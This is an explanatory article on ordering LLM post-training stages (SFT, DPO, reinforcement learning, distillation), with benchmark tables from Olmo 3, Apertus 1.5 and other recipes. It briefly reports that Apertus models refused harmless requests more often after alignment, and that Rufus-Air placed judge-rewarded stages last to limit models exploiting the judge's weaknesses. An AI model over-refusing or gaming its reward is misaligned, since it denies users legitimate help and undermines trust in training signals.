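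Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gets six answers right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group's average reward is 0.75. In the version of GRPO that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, each right answer gets a weight of 0.25 and each wrong one a weight of −0.75. Training raises or lowers the answers' probabilities in those proportions, so all eight contribute, while a preference pair would use only two. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, and the team discards the group.

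Generating fresh answers takes a lot of compute. During reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, 20 machines generated answers for the 8 machines that did the training, and those 8 still spent about three quarters of their time waiting. The 7-billion-parameter run took about 15 days, although a later repeat with better software took six.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

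In the Olmo team's comparison on the smaller Think model, reinforcement learning raised the average score across ten tests by 1.4 points after DPO and by 1.8 points directly after SFT, so most of DPO's lead remained. The results varied widely between tests.

| Test | SFT | SFT, then RLVR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, DPO, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
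| GPQA | 45.8 | 42.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 63.1 | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 82.3 |

DPO lowered the IFEval score, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its earlier level. Reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint ended half a point apart on IFEval and level on logic puzzles. Ettinger and colleagues say that the starting point matters little for skills that the reward targets directly, but coding seems to be an exception. The reward covered code too, yet reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint reached 70.7 on LiveCodeBench, below the 75.1 that DPO reached without reinforcement learning.

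GPQA, one of the noisier tests, accounts for about a third of the final 2.2-point lead, which falls to 1.6 points without it. Reinforcement learning also stopped after 1,000 steps here, while the larger Olmo 3.1 Think trained for 2,300 steps and was still improving, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

The team thinks DPO produced the lead by widening the range of problems the model could solve. With up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO checkpoint solved more problems at least once than the SFT checkpoint, even though it chose less varied tokens. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one, so the explanation is plausible. But the team didn't test it separately, and a model that starts ahead might stay ahead for other reasons.

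The main risk of putting reinforcement learning last is that it can undo some of what DPO achieved. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8. Olmo 3.1 Think's score fell from 78.6 to 69.1, the same as after SFT. In a smaller trial, training only on checkable instructions raised the IFEval score but lowered the AlpacaEval score, and the team avoided this by mixing in other prompts, including chat prompts scored by an LLM judge. The final runs also used such a mixture, so it doesn't always protect chat quality.

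### DPO after reinforcement learning

For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues put DPO after reinforcement learning. The smaller model went through online DPO only. For each prompt, it generated 12 answers, a judge scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

| Average score | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 37 development tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
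| 8B, 6 held-out tests | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| 70B, 37 development tests | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| 70B, 6 held-out tests | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

The smaller model then went through a short extra stage to align it with the project's published charter. This stage raised its development average to 55.0 and lowered its held-out average to 51.7.

DPO looks much stronger than reinforcement learning on the development tests, which the team used to guide its choices. On the held-out tests, DPO's gains shrink from 5.5 to 2.4 points and from 5.9 to 0.7, while those from reinforcement learning hold up fairly well. This is partly because the held-out tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other languages, but not chat or tool use, where DPO helped most.

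The amount of training also differed. Reinforcement learning on the smaller model used about a million sampled answers, and scores were still rising when training stopped. Online DPO sampled 12 answers for each of 242,688 prompts, or about 2.9 million answers in total. The averages describe how much each stage contributed to this recipe, but they don't establish which method is better.

The comparison on instruction following is more direct, because the first three alternatives to plain SFT listed below each add one stage to the same SFT checkpoint. Multi-IF tests how well a model follows precise instructions over several turns of conversation.

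| Training of the 8B model | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval, although no program checked during its training whether answers met the constraints. About 15% of the DPO prompts came from sets of precise instructions, and a judge of helpfulness can presumably detect when an answer ignores part of the request. Using both stages gave the best scores. Some of that gain may come from more training, since the team didn't report a run that used the same amount of compute on a longer version of either stage.

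### Why the 70B model went through offline DPO first

Reinforcement learning shortened the larger model's answers on chat tests from an average of 367 tokens to 253. Xu and colleagues then tried offline and online DPO separately, starting each from the resulting checkpoint.

| 70B model | Reinforcement learning only | Then offline DPO | Then online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
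| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

Online DPO can choose only among answers that the policy writes, so if all of them are brief, the best one is brief too. Training on the offline pairs, which contain other models' answers, brought back longer replies and doubled the chat score, but the model became worse at following instructions and produced degenerate outputs just as often. The released model went through offline and then online DPO. Its answers averaged 495 tokens, 3.3% of its outputs were degenerate, and its IFEval score was within a point of its score after reinforcement learning.

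The offline phase may be needed partly because of the settings used in the online phase. The online run in the table used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, which had worked for the smaller model. The same settings had failed on the SFT checkpoint of the older 70-billion-parameter Apertus, where they cut answers from 280 tokens to 160 and the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β largely avoided the problem there. The team lowered the learning rate for the final online phase, but didn't report a run that used gentler settings without offline DPO first.

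Ending with DPO also has drawbacks. The larger model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 75.2 to 66.7. Models of both sizes also refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones more often over the alignment stages.

| Last stage | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 86.6 to 93.4 | 87.3 to 88.8 | 69.7 to 59.8 |
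| DPO, Apertus 1.5 70B | 45.8 to 52.8 | 90.8 to 89.8 | 25.9 to 59.4 |

The two teams tested their models differently, so only the changes within each row are informative. Those changes suggest that a developer who cares most about chat has a reason to finish with preference training. Mathematics improved in both cases. Neither team ran both orders on the same model. The researchers who did so for survey opinions measured values, not abilities, so the better order for a general assistant is still an open question.

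### Recipes that put preferences into a reward

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe without DPO, built on a public base model with 106 billion parameters. SFT on about 9 million examples comes first, followed by six reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. The recipe ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although a judge model provides the reward and the team collected no new human labels.

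The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit flaws in the reward. Mathematics and code came first because a program can check the answers. Rewards from a judge on open-ended answers are easier to exploit, so they came last, which left the model less time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Instruction following also used a judge but came early, because the model could already do most of what the judge rewarded and the team saw no serious exploitation.

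Rufus-Air's preference stage raised its win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a chat test, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. The official post-trained version of the same base model still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. Apertus 1.5 used DPO for a similar purpose. Rufus-Air made its large preference gains without DPO, though DPO might have done as well or better.

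The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order for a much smaller model, which uses about 0.7 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token. After SFT, the model goes through reinforcement learning on mathematics and puzzles, then on a set of 400 tasks that adapt in difficulty, then on mathematics and code. A short final stage covers chat style, instruction following and preferences. (The recipe also uses DPPO, which limits reinforcement learning updates and is unrelated to DPO.) The report's headline mathematics and coding scores come from the checkpoint before the final stage, so they can't show whether learning preferences made the model worse at anything.

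### Distilling several specialists into one model

Some of the largest open recipes of 2026 go further and train a separate model for each domain. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert and Timbers trace this approach from Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 to DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which use more than ten specialists each. Each specialist goes through SFT and reinforcement learning in its own domain. The developers then combine the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, using them as teachers for one general student model.

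The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that domain assigns probabilities to the tokens at each position. Training reduces the student's KL divergence from the teacher at each position. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, training lowers the student's probability for that token. An answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 such comparisons, while a preference pair provides one judgement on two whole answers.

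Lambert and Timbers point out that separate teams can build specialists in parallel. Using specialists also avoids one long run that mixes mathematics, code and tool use, in which improving one skill eventually worsens another. But specialists can be hard to combine. Nvidia found that teachers trained very differently from the student gave it poor guidance, because the student's answers were unlike their own. Other developers don't use this kind of distillation. For MAI-Thinking-1, for example, Microsoft merged three specialists through SFT on their outputs, then ran more reinforcement learning.

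### Why leading recipes dropped DPO, and who may still want it

Olmo 3's SFT data consisted largely of answers written by other developers' models, which differ a good deal from what its base model would write. Lambert thinks training on these answers leaves small flaws that DPO fixes, and that DPO has less to fix when developers generate SFT data with their own models. The Olmo 3 results fit this explanation, but a proper test would add DPO to a recipe whose SFT data came from the model itself, and Lambert reports no such experiment.

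Timbers suspects that DPO is absent from the leading recipes partly because it went out of fashion. He notes that preference-based reinforcement learning had also become unpopular when Nvidia reported large gains from a stage of it in Nemotron 3 Super. If he is right, DPO's absence is weak evidence against the method. Both men worked on Olmo 3, so they know DPO well but also have some stake in its reputation.

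Lambert still expects DPO to work for teams that are starting a recipe and need gains that take few resources. With offline DPO, a team can generate and check all its pairs in advance and doesn't need machines to produce answers during training. Lambert says the Allen Institute kept three simple stages partly because it couldn't coordinate as many parallel projects as a larger company can. Verma's book, based on work with one or a few graphics processors, likewise includes a web-agent pipeline that runs SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning.

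All of this concerns developers who publish their methods. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google still use DPO at any stage, how much preference data they use, or how they order their training stages. Lambert says laboratories are especially reluctant to reveal how they divide computing between pretraining and post-training. He also warns that published recipes reflect what their developers chose to describe, so two that look different may be more similar in practice.

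### Whether the weakness lies in the loss or the data

Fresh answers helped a great deal on IFEval, which suggests that the DPO loss itself wasn't the problem. Other results from Apertus 1.5 are more mixed. The scores below come from an earlier SFT checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Development average | Held-out average | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.4 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 20.4 |
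| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 80.8 | 49.9 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 83.9 | 38.6 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 | 85.0 | 49.4 |

Offline DPO came within 0.6 points of online DPO on the development average and scored far higher on AlpacaEval. A model can evidently learn things from fixed pairs that it would rarely discover by sampling its own answers, such as a fuller style of reply. Running offline and then online DPO kept most of the advantages of both. The team eventually dropped the offline phase for the smaller model because mixing offline and online pairs did not clearly help on the final SFT checkpoints.

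The comparison also changes more than the source of the answers. The two versions used different forms of the loss and different values of β. Online DPO used a smaller judge that rated only helpfulness, and its learning rate was five times as high.

A software fault in an earlier set of trials helps to separate these. The supposedly online runs kept sampling answers from the starting checkpoint instead of the current policy, so they were in effect offline DPO on the model's own answers. IFEval still rose from 71.7 to 77.8, about as much as in the later online run, while offline DPO on other models' answers reached only 72.6. With the learning rate lowered to match the offline run, the score was still 77.5, so the higher rate doesn't explain the difference.

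For instruction following, the main weakness of the offline data was probably that other models had written the answers, not that the set was fixed. Nearly 97% of the rejected answers in the final offline set scored below 2 out of 5. A model that already follows most instructions would seldom write anything so poor, so those pairs contain little information about its own mistakes. But the judge and the form of the loss also differed between the runs, and either could have contributed. A cleaner test would keep the judge, loss and settings the same and change only which models wrote the answers and how often the team refreshed them.

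These results also don't fully rule out the DPO loss as a limitation. Online DPO trains on two of the 12 answers it samples and ignores how far apart their scores are, whereas reinforcement learning can use every answer and the size of its reward. Both DPO stages also ran with reasoning traces switched off, so the Apertus experiments can't show whether online DPO could match reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems, where leading developers now rely most on the latter.
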